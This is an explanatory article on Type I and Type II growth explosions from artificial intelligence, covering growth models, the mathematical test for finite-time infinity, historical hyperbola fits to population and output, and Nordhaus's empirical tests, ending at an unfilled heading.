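# Type I and Type II growth explosions from artificial intelligence

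## What the two types of growth explosion are

In a growth explosion, an economy's growth rate rises without limit. Artificial intelligence is the main reason economists now study this possibility. If machines could do people's work, including invention, a richer economy could build more machines to work and invent, and might then grow faster as it became richer. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (circulated in 2017 and published as a book chapter in 2019), distinguishes two types. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates "increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time". In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

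The difference between the two types hardly shows at first. Take three economies that all start with output of 1 and growth of 2.5 percent a year. The first keeps growing at 2.5 percent. In the second, the growth rate doubles every 20 years forever, which makes it a Type I explosion. In the third, output after t years equals 40/(40 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 40, so this is a Type II explosion.

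| Year | Steady growth: rate, output | Type I: rate, output | Type II: rate, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5%, 1.0 | 2.5%, 1.0 | 2.5%, 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.5%, 1.6 | 5%, 2.1 | 5%, 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.5%, 2.1 | 7%, 3.7 | 10%, 4.0 |
| 39 | 2.5%, 2.7 | 10%, 7.9 | 100%, 40 |
| 40 | 2.5%, 2.7 | 10%, 8.7 | infinite |
| 60 | 2.5%, 4.5 | 20%, 156 | no value |

In year 20, the Type I economy is slightly larger. Both economies are growing at 5 percent, and a statistician living then would have a hard time telling from the record which one would reach infinite output in just 20 years.

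Most effects of new technology on an economy are much milder than either type of explosion. Suppose every warehouse in a country installs better sorting software and national output rises by 1 percent. Growth then continues at its old rate from a slightly higher level. A more powerful technology might lift growth from 2 percent to 4 percent and hold it there, so that output doubles about every 18 years instead of every 35. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) mark the one-off rise with a plus sign, the permanently higher rate with two plus signs, and the explosions with I and II.

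A constant growth rate never counts as an explosion, however high it is. The types describe the shape of a growth path, not its speed. An economy whose growth rate doubled once every thousand years forever would be undergoing a Type I explosion, though too slowly for anyone to notice in their lifetime. Other authors use the words differently. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, whatever the shape of the path. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use "explosive" for superexponential growth, meaning growth that eventually overtakes every path with a constant growth rate. This covers both types. They also use "singularity", the common name for a Type II explosion.

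A Type II model predicts infinite output at a finite date, the singularity, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual view is that the model will stop matching reality some time before then, much as exponential growth describes an animal population well until food or space runs short. On this view, a Type II model describes the years before the singularity and implies that something outside the model must limit growth by that date, whereas a Type I model implies no such date.

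### The idea before the economists

The idea was first about intelligence rather than output. Aghion and colleagues note that people often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with first suggesting a coming singularity in technology. The best-known early statement is from 1965, by another mathematician, I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord points out that Good only implies the repetition, in which each better machine designs a better one still. Aghion and colleagues associate Good with infinite intelligence in finite time, but his passage contains no rate or date, and it fits a Type I explosion just as well.

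In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for a model in which artificial researchers speed up progress in computing and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicted the singularity for around 2045.

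These dates refer to more than one kind of event. Aghion and colleagues say in a footnote that Vinge appears to predict a Type II explosion, while Kurzweil appears to expect a Type I explosion, with a new regime of growth starting in 2045. The word "appears" is fair in Vinge's case. He wrote that progress would produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", but ever shorter intervals add up to a finite length of time only if they shrink fast enough.

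Economists added the rest of the economy to the analysis. Trammell and Korinek observe that most of the earlier models were not attempts to fit AI into standard economic theory. A machine might become vastly more intelligent without making the economy much larger, if output also depended on things that intelligence could not speed up. Aghion and colleagues therefore defined their two types by what happens to growth and output, and treated superintelligence as one of several possible routes to an explosion.

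### Output, machines and ideas

The models need only a few parts. A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. A production function is a recipe that turns inputs into output. In a bakery the inputs are ovens and bakers and the output is bread; for a whole economy, economists write Y for output, K for capital (machines and buildings) and L for labour. The workhorse is the Cobb-Douglas function:

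Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here A is the level of technology, and the exponent α measures how strongly output depends on capital. If α is one third, doubling the ovens without adding bakers raises output by only 26 percent, and doubling output takes eight times as many ovens. Doubling both ovens and bakers doubles output, because the owner can open a second, identical bakery.

Each year the economy saves a share s of its output Y and invests it in new machines, while a fraction δ of the old ones wears out, so capital K changes by sY − δK. An economy that produces 100, saves 20 and loses 15 to wear ends the year with 5 more units of capital. Aghion and colleagues hold s constant in all their models, so more output always means more new machines. Trammell and Korinek report that s has been roughly constant in developed countries over the past century.

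Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a talk by chapter co-author Charles Jones, starts with the example of an apple, which nobody else can eat once one person has eaten it. Billions of people, however, can benefit from the same vaccine design. Similarly, a firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but one new idea can make all of them more productive. Doubling capital and labour doubles output even if the stock of ideas stays the same, so doubling ideas as well more than doubles output. In the formula above, it quadruples output.

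A second equation, the idea production function, gives the flow of new ideas. In its simplest form:

new ideas per year = (research input)^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ captures crowding among researchers. If λ is one half, it takes four times the research input to get twice the ideas, because some of the researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. With φ equal to 1, a fixed research staff adds the same percentage to the stock of ideas every year. Below 1 the percentage falls as the stock grows, and below zero the number of new ideas falls too. (Ord writes this exponent as 1 − β, as do Trammell and Korinek in the 2025 revision of their survey.)

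Once machines take part in research, capital also enters the idea production function, with exponent β, just as it enters goods production with exponent α. The loop gain γ combines the exponents into one number that measures how strongly ideas raise capital and capital in turn raises ideas.

### Tasks, complements and substitutes

Economists model automation by dividing production into tasks. In the framework that Aghion and colleagues use, a task needs labour until someone automates it, after which a machine can do it instead, as happened with weaving in the Industrial Revolution. When tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, α can be read as the share of tasks that machines do in making goods, and β as the share they do in research.

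How much that helps depends on how well tasks can substitute for one another. Trammell and Korinek use left and right shoes as an example of perfect complements, because a hundred extra left shoes are worth nothing without right ones. Factory-made and handmade goods are close substitutes, and as factory-made goods became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them. When goods are complements, people spend a smaller share on those that become plentiful. Food once took up much more of people's incomes than it does now, because it was scarce and little else could replace it.

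The substitution parameter ρ puts a number on this. It is negative for complements, zero for the Cobb-Douglas case and positive for substitutes, up to 1 for perfect ones. The elasticity of substitution, a more common measure in economics, equals 1/(1 − ρ). A standard production function built on ρ is:

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With one unit of capital, one unit of labour and ρ = −1, output is 0.5. Increasing capital to 100 units raises output to 0.99, but no amount of capital can raise it above 1 because there is only one unit of labour. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the same increase in capital raises output from 4 to 121, and adding more capital can raise it without limit.

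For capital and labour as a whole, Trammell and Korinek put ρ today at or below zero. Jones (2026) illustrates this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with the desktop computer, which now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because even though the computer can invert a matrix in an instant, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

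### Two percent a year, and the missing link

Any forecast of a growth explosion has to start from the historical record. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold increase. Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time, but Jones stresses that none of them changed the growth rate for long. One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find, so each great invention only kept growth from slowing. AI could have the same effect.

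More machines alone could not have sustained the 2 percent growth. Davidson imagines adding machines while the number of workers and the level of technology stay fixed. Eventually workers have as many machines as they can use, and another adds almost nothing. Lasting growth in income per person therefore has to come from better technology. People have developed that technology, and keeping growth steady has taken ever more of them. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, while the growth rate has stayed the same.

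Over a longer stretch of history, growth accelerated. In the data Davidson uses, growth of gross world product first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The early figures are much less reliable than the modern ones, and Davidson gives them less weight in forecasting the near future. A plausible explanation for the acceleration is that more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880 that loop broke in the richest countries, because people there began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output was still invested in machines, but it no longer led to more people.

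Human labour matters so much in these models because it is the one input that extra output does not increase. As long as production and research both need it, it limits growth. Machines that could do the same work would restore the feedback between output and inputs, since an economy with twice the output can build twice as many of them. In Trammell and Korinek's terms, automating production lets machines replicate themselves, and automating research lets them improve themselves. This feedback does not guarantee an explosion. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, each round of feedback adds less than the one before, and growth can speed up for a while without exploding.

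## How to tell endless acceleration from infinity in finite time

Whether feedback leads to an explosion, and to which type, depends on how strongly growth responds to what has already accumulated. The simplest case has a single quantity A that feeds on itself. It could be the stock of ideas, total output or the capability of AI systems. Suppose it changes at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here dA/dt is the amount added to A per year, k is a positive constant and r is the strength of the feedback. Doubling A doubles the yearly addition if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. The exponent r includes every way A affects its own growth, so it can exceed 1 even when φ, the direct effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, is below 1.

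### Straight lines, exponentials and hyperbolas

If r is 0, A gains the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls as A gets larger. If r is one half, A grows roughly with the square of time, and its growth rate still falls toward zero. If r is 0.999, A grows roughly like t^1000, which every exponential eventually overtakes. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially at the constant rate k.

Above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the solution is a hyperbola:

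A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r−1)), with t* = 1 / ((r−1) × k × A₀^(r−1))

A₀ is the starting level and t* is the explosion date. As t approaches t*, the denominator goes to zero and A passes every finite level. The term k × A₀^(r−1) is the growth rate at the start, so the time left until infinity is 1 / ((r − 1) × the current growth rate). For an economy growing at 2 percent a year, the time left is 50 years if r is 2, 100 years if r is 1.5 and 5,000 years if r is 1.01.

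An infinite number of doublings can fit into a finite time if each one is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population that starts growing at 2 percent a year and whose growth rate jumps to twice its previous value each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second half as long, the third a quarter as long, and the infinite series adds up to 69.3 years.

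Because r − 1 is in the denominator of the explosion date, small errors in r change the date a lot when r is close to 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who is sure that r exceeds 1 but cannot rule out values arbitrarily close to 1. For this forecaster, an explosion is certain, but the average waiting time is infinite. In the paper's illustration, AI software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The median time to infinity is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years.

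Power laws cannot produce a Type I explosion, because growth is exponential when r is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is any larger. Economists usually work with power laws, and Ord argues that recent models of AI improving itself therefore fail to distinguish the two types.

### A test for infinity

To separate the types, Ord lets the rate of change be any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

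Growth is superexponential if f(A) is always positive and the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level as A grows. Reaching infinity at a finite date takes more. At level A, climbing a further small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time for the whole climb is the sum of all these steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, its value is the explosion date, and the explosion is Type II. If it grows without limit, A never reaches infinity. Mathematicians call this the Osgood condition. Li and colleagues prove that it also works when progress comes in equal-sized jumps at random times, provided the rate of jumps only rises or only falls as A grows. Randomness then affects when an explosion happens, but not whether it happens.

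The function f(A) = A × ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm, meets the condition for superexponential growth but fails the integral test. (A has to start above 1, so that the logarithm is positive.) The growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit. But each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas under a power law each doubling multiplies it. As a result, the nth doubling takes a time of roughly 1/n, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no finite sum. The solution is

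A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

This is doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, and the explosion is Type I.

A slightly stronger feedback changes the type. With f(A) = A × (ln A)², the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n² units of time, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is about 1.64, so the explosion is Type II. Ord suggests one way a real process could fall in the thin band of functions between exponential growth and infinity in finite time, though one might doubt that any would. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn only a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A × ln A. Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form to a power law, because he found it hard to see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

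The suggestion is fragile, because growth drops out of the band if ideas also get even slightly harder to find. Ord treats the case as more than a footnote because each round of improvement also takes time. This delay makes Type I explosions much easier to get. It can also rule out Type II explosions altogether, as Li and colleagues confirm for a fixed lag.

### Two economies that start at 2 percent

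Let A now stand for output, starting at 1, in two economies that both begin with growth of 2 percent a year. In the first, a version of the borderline case, the growth rate is 0.02 × (1 + ln A). In year t it equals 0.02 × e^(0.02t), so it doubles about every 35 years forever. In the second, the growth rate is 0.02 × √A, which is a power law with r equal to 1.5, and output reaches infinity in year 100.

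| Year | Type I: growth rate | Type II: growth rate | Type I: output | Type II: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 5.4% | 4% | 5.6 | 4 |
| 80 | 9.9% | 10% | 52 | 25 |
| 90 | 12.1% | 20% | 156 | 100 |
| 99 | 14.5% | 200% | 514 | 10,000 |

The Type I economy grows faster than the Type II economy for almost 80 years and stays larger until year 93. In year 80, when both are growing at about 10 percent a year, the Type I economy is twice the size of the Type II economy, which reaches infinity in year 100. The Type I economy's growth rate reaches 200 percent a year in year 230.

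An economist who compared the two growth records in year 75 would probably pick the wrong economy as the one heading for infinity. A better clue is how the growth rate changes as output rises. When output doubles, the growth rate of the Type I economy rises by about 1.4 percentage points, while that of the Type II economy rises by 41 percent of its previous value. With clean data, an economist could see this difference well before year 80.

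But the data only cover levels of output that the economy has already reached, whereas the integral runs to infinity. Two economies could have the same f(A) up to any given level and differ beyond it. Ord concludes that, without a strong assumption about the form of f(A), measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a Type II explosion. Suppose some measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would grow superexponentially but never reach infinity. Ord would still count it as some evidence for a Type II explosion if A's rate of change rose more than in proportion to A. That seems right, but it is evidence only about the measured part of the curve.

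The opposite mistake can also happen, because growth that reaches infinity in finite time can look modest until just before it does. If f(A) equals e^A and A starts at 1, A is still only about 10 after 99.99 percent of the time it takes to reach infinity.

Whether growth counts as an explosion also depends on the measure. If A grows doubly exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially, so an explosion on one scale is steady growth on the other. If A reaches infinity in finite time, its logarithm does so on the same date, but other changes of scale can remove the infinity. Ord's example is an AI system's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. Nothing impossible happens in this case, because the same progress measured as the percentage of correct answers ends at 100 percent.

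### Hyperbolas in the historical record

The best-known attempt to find a hyperbola in real data concerned the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, they reasoned, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Humans can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They let the growth rate depend on a power of the population and obtained

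N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ is the number of years left until it becomes infinite. This corresponds to an r of just over 2. The formula deviated from the estimates by about 7 percent on average and put infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. For their title the researchers chose Friday, 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, interviewed for the occasion, calls that choice a joke.

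The day has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The formula had done well for decades. Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs also interviewed, says its projections began to falter only around 1993. After that the error grew fast. For the middle of 2023 the formula gives about 54 billion people, almost seven times the actual number. Cohen says the error arose because the model did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

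Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same curve from feedback between ideas and population. If technology limits how many people the land can feed, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so r equals 2. Besides fitting a curve to world totals, Kremer compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison supports the feedback better than a good fit does, because many mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

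*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) extended the fits to world output. It used estimates of population and gross world product from year 0 to 1998 and placed a singularity for both at 2052, give or take ten years. It fitted a hyperbola to the logarithm of output, which implies even faster growth than an ordinary hyperbola.

Their own tests show that the data do little to restrict the date. With the singularity fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the population curve fitted reasonably well each time. When they fitted a simple power law without fixing the date, the result was 2078. They warn that many different solutions fit almost equally well, and they narrowed the range only by adding regular oscillations around the curve. Adding such a feature nearly always improves a fit, so the ten-year margin probably understates the uncertainty.

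A longer record also casts doubt on a single hyperbola throughout history. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/N against time from 10,000 BCE to 2023, where N is population. On this plot, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then slowly accelerated. The data followed the steep hyperbola, which points to infinity in 2030, only between about 1700 and 2000. Since then they have bent away from it, and Yakovenko expects population to peak around 2030 instead.

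The curve that fits the data before 1700 also reaches infinity, but in the year 3130. When industry and fossil fuels changed the pace of growth, the date moved 1,100 years closer. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Yakovenko's results suggest that Charlemagne would have been much further off, since nothing in the population record of his time pointed to the change around 1700.

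The historical fits therefore support acceleration more strongly than they support any particular exponent or date. Some of the disagreement about them concerns only the exact exponent. A critic can reject the claim that the growth rate has been strictly proportional to the level, which means an r of exactly 2. The data may still be consistent with an r of 1.5, which would also be a Type II explosion.

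### How soon acceleration shows

Historical data are sparse and rough. Li and colleagues calculated how much better an observer could do by watching AI research closely, under conditions that strongly favour the observer. In their model, ideas arrive at random times and each one multiplies AI capability by the same factor. The observer sees every idea and knows their initial arrival rate. The observer must then decide whether ideas keep arriving at that rate or each idea speeds up the arrival of the next by a known percentage.

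Evidence of acceleration builds up faster as more ideas arrive. If each idea speeds up arrivals by 1 percent, the tenth waiting time is about 10 percent shorter than it would be under steady progress, and the hundredth is more than 50 percent shorter. The evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas. An acceleration one-eighth as strong therefore takes only about four times as many ideas to detect.

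The table gives the results for an error rate of at most 5 percent, assuming that r is 1.39 and that capability initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left until infinity | Share of expected time left |
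|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| Adds 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

An observer can detect acceleration with more than half of the expected time still to go if progress consists of many small steps, but only when the process is almost over if it consists of a few large ones.

Real observers would do worse because they would not know in advance how strong the acceleration is. No fixed number of ideas would then guarantee detection, since the acceleration could always be too weak to detect from that many. It is also unclear what counts as an idea. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. An observer could reasonably have counted 722 ideas, 372, or some much smaller number that mattered for later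 research.

The test compares acceleration with steady exponential growth. Ideas would also arrive faster and faster in a Type I explosion, so a positive result would not show which type was under way.

### Infinity as the point where the model fails

The researchers who fitted hyperbolas to historical data, like the modellers of AI, did not forecast a literal infinity. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed preventing it by limiting the average family to just over two children. Johansen and Sornette call singularities idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

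According to *Financial bubbles*, economists and finance researchers automatically discard models that reach infinity in finite time, because economic theory requires a solution at every point in time. Physicists routinely use such models to identify what their equations leave out.

The physicists' habit seems better here, as long as readers understand that the model can fail long before the explosion date. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent around 1970, more than half a century before the date when von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that population would become infinite. A model that fails early can still be useful. Ord points out that a hyperbola might describe only a short period and still cover an enormous range of capability. If the Type II economy in the earlier table left its curve in year 90, ten years before the curve reaches infinity, its output would already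 have grown a hundredfold.

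## Automating the production of goods

In the simplest model of an AI-driven growth explosion, machines take over all the work of making goods, while technology keeps improving at its old pace. This model, the first of four examples that Aghion and colleagues give, produces a Type I explosion.

### When machines make the machines

If machines do every task, labour drops out of the production function, and what remains is

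Y = A × K

When machines can produce goods without human workers, the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. Economists call this the AK model. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Capital still changes by sY − δK a year. Replacing Y with A × K and dividing by K gives a growth rate of capital of sA − δ. Output is the product of A and K, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If technology improves at rate g,

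growth rate of output = g + sA − δ

Suppose 100 units of capital produce 50 units of output a year, so A is 0.5. The economy saves 20 percent of its output, which buys 10 new units of capital, and 5 old ones wear out. Capital grows by 5 percent a year. If technology does not improve, output also grows by 5 percent a year forever. That may be much faster than before automation, but the growth rate is constant, so it is not an explosion.

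If technology improves by 2 percent a year instead, growth starts at 7 percent. After 35 years, A has doubled, so the same saving rate adds 20 percent to the capital stock each year before depreciation.

| Year | Constant A: growth rate | Constant A: output | Rising A: growth rate | Rising A: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| 35 | 5% | 5.8 | 17% | 56 |
| 70 | 5% | 33 | 38% | 530,000 |

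Inventors in the second economy never get any faster. Growth accelerates because their steady 2 percent applies to machines that build more machines.

The growth rate is finite at every date because the level of technology, A, is finite. Once output, Y, is large, the growth rate is close to g × ln Y, which is the borderline case between exponential growth and a Type II explosion. Here it follows from ordinary assumptions, because technology improves independently of output.

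The improvement does not have to be exponential either. Trammell and Korinek note that a constant number of human researchers is enough, since they keep raising A without limit even if ideas get harder to find. Growth would then accelerate more slowly, and would level off only if A approached a ceiling.

### Explosions with people still at work

Even without full automation, the economy will come to behave like an AK model if capital substitutes easily for labour, with ρ above zero. In the earlier example with one worker, 100 units of capital and a ρ of 0.5, output was 121, so the worker added 21 percent to what the capital would produce alone. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,201 and the worker adds 2 percent.

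Ignoring depreciation, when ρ is below zero, long-run growth is the smaller of sA and the rate at which technology raises labour productivity. When ρ is above zero, it is the larger of the two. If sA is 10 percent and the other rate is 2 percent, raising ρ from below zero to above it is enough to lift growth from 2 percent to 10 percent. If A then keeps rising, the result is a Type I explosion.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, where ρ is zero, the outcome depends on the automated share α. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the extra capital raises output again. The long-run growth rate of output per person is therefore g/(1 − α). With g at 2 percent, this is 3 percent if machines do a third of the tasks, 4 percent if they do half and 20 percent if they do nine-tenths. Each of these rates is constant, and growth explodes only if the automated share keeps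 rising toward one while A rises. If A is constant, growth rises only to sA as the automated share approaches one.

This formula describes the past poorly. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and capital's share of income should both have been rising, but Aghion and colleagues point out that they were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people may have invented new tasks for labour as fast as they automated old ones. Another possible explanation is that tasks are complements, in which case automation can approach completion forever without making growth explode.

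Which goods the machines can make also matters. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines can build machines without human labour, but consumer goods still require it. Capital grows as in the AK model. If consumer goods combine capital and labour in Cobb-Douglas form with α at one third, consumption grows a third as fast as capital, so consumption also explodes if A keeps rising.

In a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, which Trammell and Korinek simplify, robots can replace people in making goods, but building robots also takes labour. If only people can supply that labour, their number limits the number of robots, and output reaches a ceiling. Growth can continue without better technology only if a robot assigned to building robots can produce more than one robot, given enough capital. Mookherjee and Ray named this condition after John von Neumann, who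 had studied machines that copy themselves.

### When production improves technology

In all these cases, technology improves at a pace that doesn't depend on how much the economy produces. If it does depend on output, the explosion can become Type II.

Suppose a fully automated economy learns from experience, and A rises in proportion to Y^0.1. The effect is weak, since doubling output makes machines only 7 percent more productive. But the growth rate now rises with a power of output, which is enough to make output infinite at a finite date. If this economy starts with the same A, saving and wear as the earlier example, it grows by 5.6 percent a year at first. In year 70 it is growing by 16 percent a year, while the Type I economy is growing by 38 percent. Its output becomes infinite in year 125, when the Type I economy is growing by 119 percent a year.

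Economists call this kind of improvement learning by doing. A factory usually needs fewer hours for its hundredth aircraft than for its first. Trammell and Korinek set out a model, inspired by work that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2001, in which machines do only a share α of the tasks:

Y = (A × K)^α × L^(1−α)

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

The second equation is an idea production function with output in place of research, where θ is a positive constant. New ideas come from producing goods, and nobody in this economy does research.

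To see when growth explodes, suppose that capital keeps pace with output and that labour is constant. The first equation then makes Y proportional to A^(α/(1−α)). Putting this into the second equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to

A^(λα/(1−α) − (1−φ))

In the exponent, λα/(1−α) is the strength of the loop from technology to output and back, and 1 − φ is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. If the loop is stronger than the drag, the growth rate rises with a power of A and the explosion is Type II. This happens when the automated share α exceeds

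(1 − φ) / (1 − φ + λ)

In reality, capital lags behind output when growth accelerates, but Trammell and Korinek confirm that the threshold still holds. If λ is 1, the threshold is one half when φ is 0 and three quarters when φ is −2, where ideas get harder to find much faster. The threshold is below one for any φ, so full automation always exceeds it.

Below the threshold, output growth settles at a constant multiple of labour force growth. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, the threshold is reached when machines do half of the tasks. Output grows twice as fast as the labour force if machines do a third of the tasks, 5.5 times as fast if they do 45 percent, and more than 25 times as fast if they do 49 percent. At one half, a growing labour force produces a Type I explosion. Above one half, the explosion is Type II even if the labour force is constant.

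*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the loop in a way that fits current AI. A system needs data about a task to do it well, and much of this data comes from people or machines doing the task. For example, recordings of a self-driving taxi's trips can help train the system that drives later ones. In the model, either people or machines can do any task, and machines get better at a task as data about it accumulates. Data never wears out, but each additional unit helps less than the one before. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people.

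With a fixed amount of capital, the loop is weak. If tasks are complementary enough, machines end up doing almost all of them, but the share left to people shrinks slowly, as a power of time. Strong feedback in a few data-rich sectors can even delay automation elsewhere, because those sectors attract the capital. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that fixed capital may describe the short run, when supply chains prevent computing power from expanding quickly.

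Once capital can accumulate, output reaches infinity at a finite date. They prove this even for strongly complementary tasks, steeply diminishing returns to data and capital that wears out quickly. More output means more data, which makes machines more productive, and part of the extra output becomes new machines. The productivity of capital then rises with a power of output, as in the example with the exponent of 0.1. Complementary tasks do not stop the explosion, because eventually no task remains that only people can do.

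The proof covers tasks that are all alike and cannot use one another's data. Farboodi and colleagues regard this as the most pessimistic case, since shared data would speed up progress. The proof also assumes, much more optimistically, that more data keeps improving machines at every task without limit. If performance levelled off at every task, A would stop rising and the economy would grow at the steady rate of an ordinary AK model. If it levelled off only at some essential tasks, before machines could replace people there, labour could still limit growth.

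### Nordhaus's tests

If machines are about to drive growth on their own, economic statistics might show it in advance. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for this and ran them on American data. He observes that "the economy does not run on bits alone", so cheap computing can transform growth only if it replaces other things easily enough, either in what people buy or in how firms produce.

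Nordhaus's model of production is the variant with ρ above zero. It combines labour, which is constant or grows slowly, with "information capital", whose productivity rises at a fast, constant rate. In his illustration, that rate is 10 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25 (ρ = 0.2). Economic growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. Wage growth does too, reaching 200 percent a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income is shrinking toward zero. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson about the paper, notes that growth accelerates in this model without any change in the rate of innovation. Nordhaus counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity, but the explosion in his model is Type I.

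Nordhaus first tested whether people spend a rising share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would move overall growth toward that of the fastest-improving industries. In data on up to 90 categories of consumer spending between 1929 and 2012, goods that became relatively cheaper tended to take a slightly smaller share, which slowed consumption growth by at most about 0.1 percentage points a year. Trammell and Korinek add that even a rising share would not have pointed to an explosion, since this mechanism can only raise growth to a higher steady rate.

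Six further tests concerned production.

| Expected sign of a singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, declining slightly | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Decline slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
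| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, but information equipment fell after 1990 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Even the positive results pointed to a distant date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Extending the trend since 2000 in a straight line, he found that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He calls such projections primitive, and his own model implies that the dates are probably too late, because capital accumulates faster and faster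 as the explosion approaches.

In the final version of the paper, published in 2021, Nordhaus dropped the tests on capital goods prices and wages. He replaced them with tests of whether capital substitutes easily for labour and whether official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution were too close to 1 to settle the first question. He still concluded that the singularity was not near.

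Several of the six tests measure nearly the same thing, so together they provide less evidence than six independent tests would. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, grouped them into two basic pieces of evidence against a singularity soon. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, the participant would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 percent, while still giving some weight to an early date.

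### The tests since 2021

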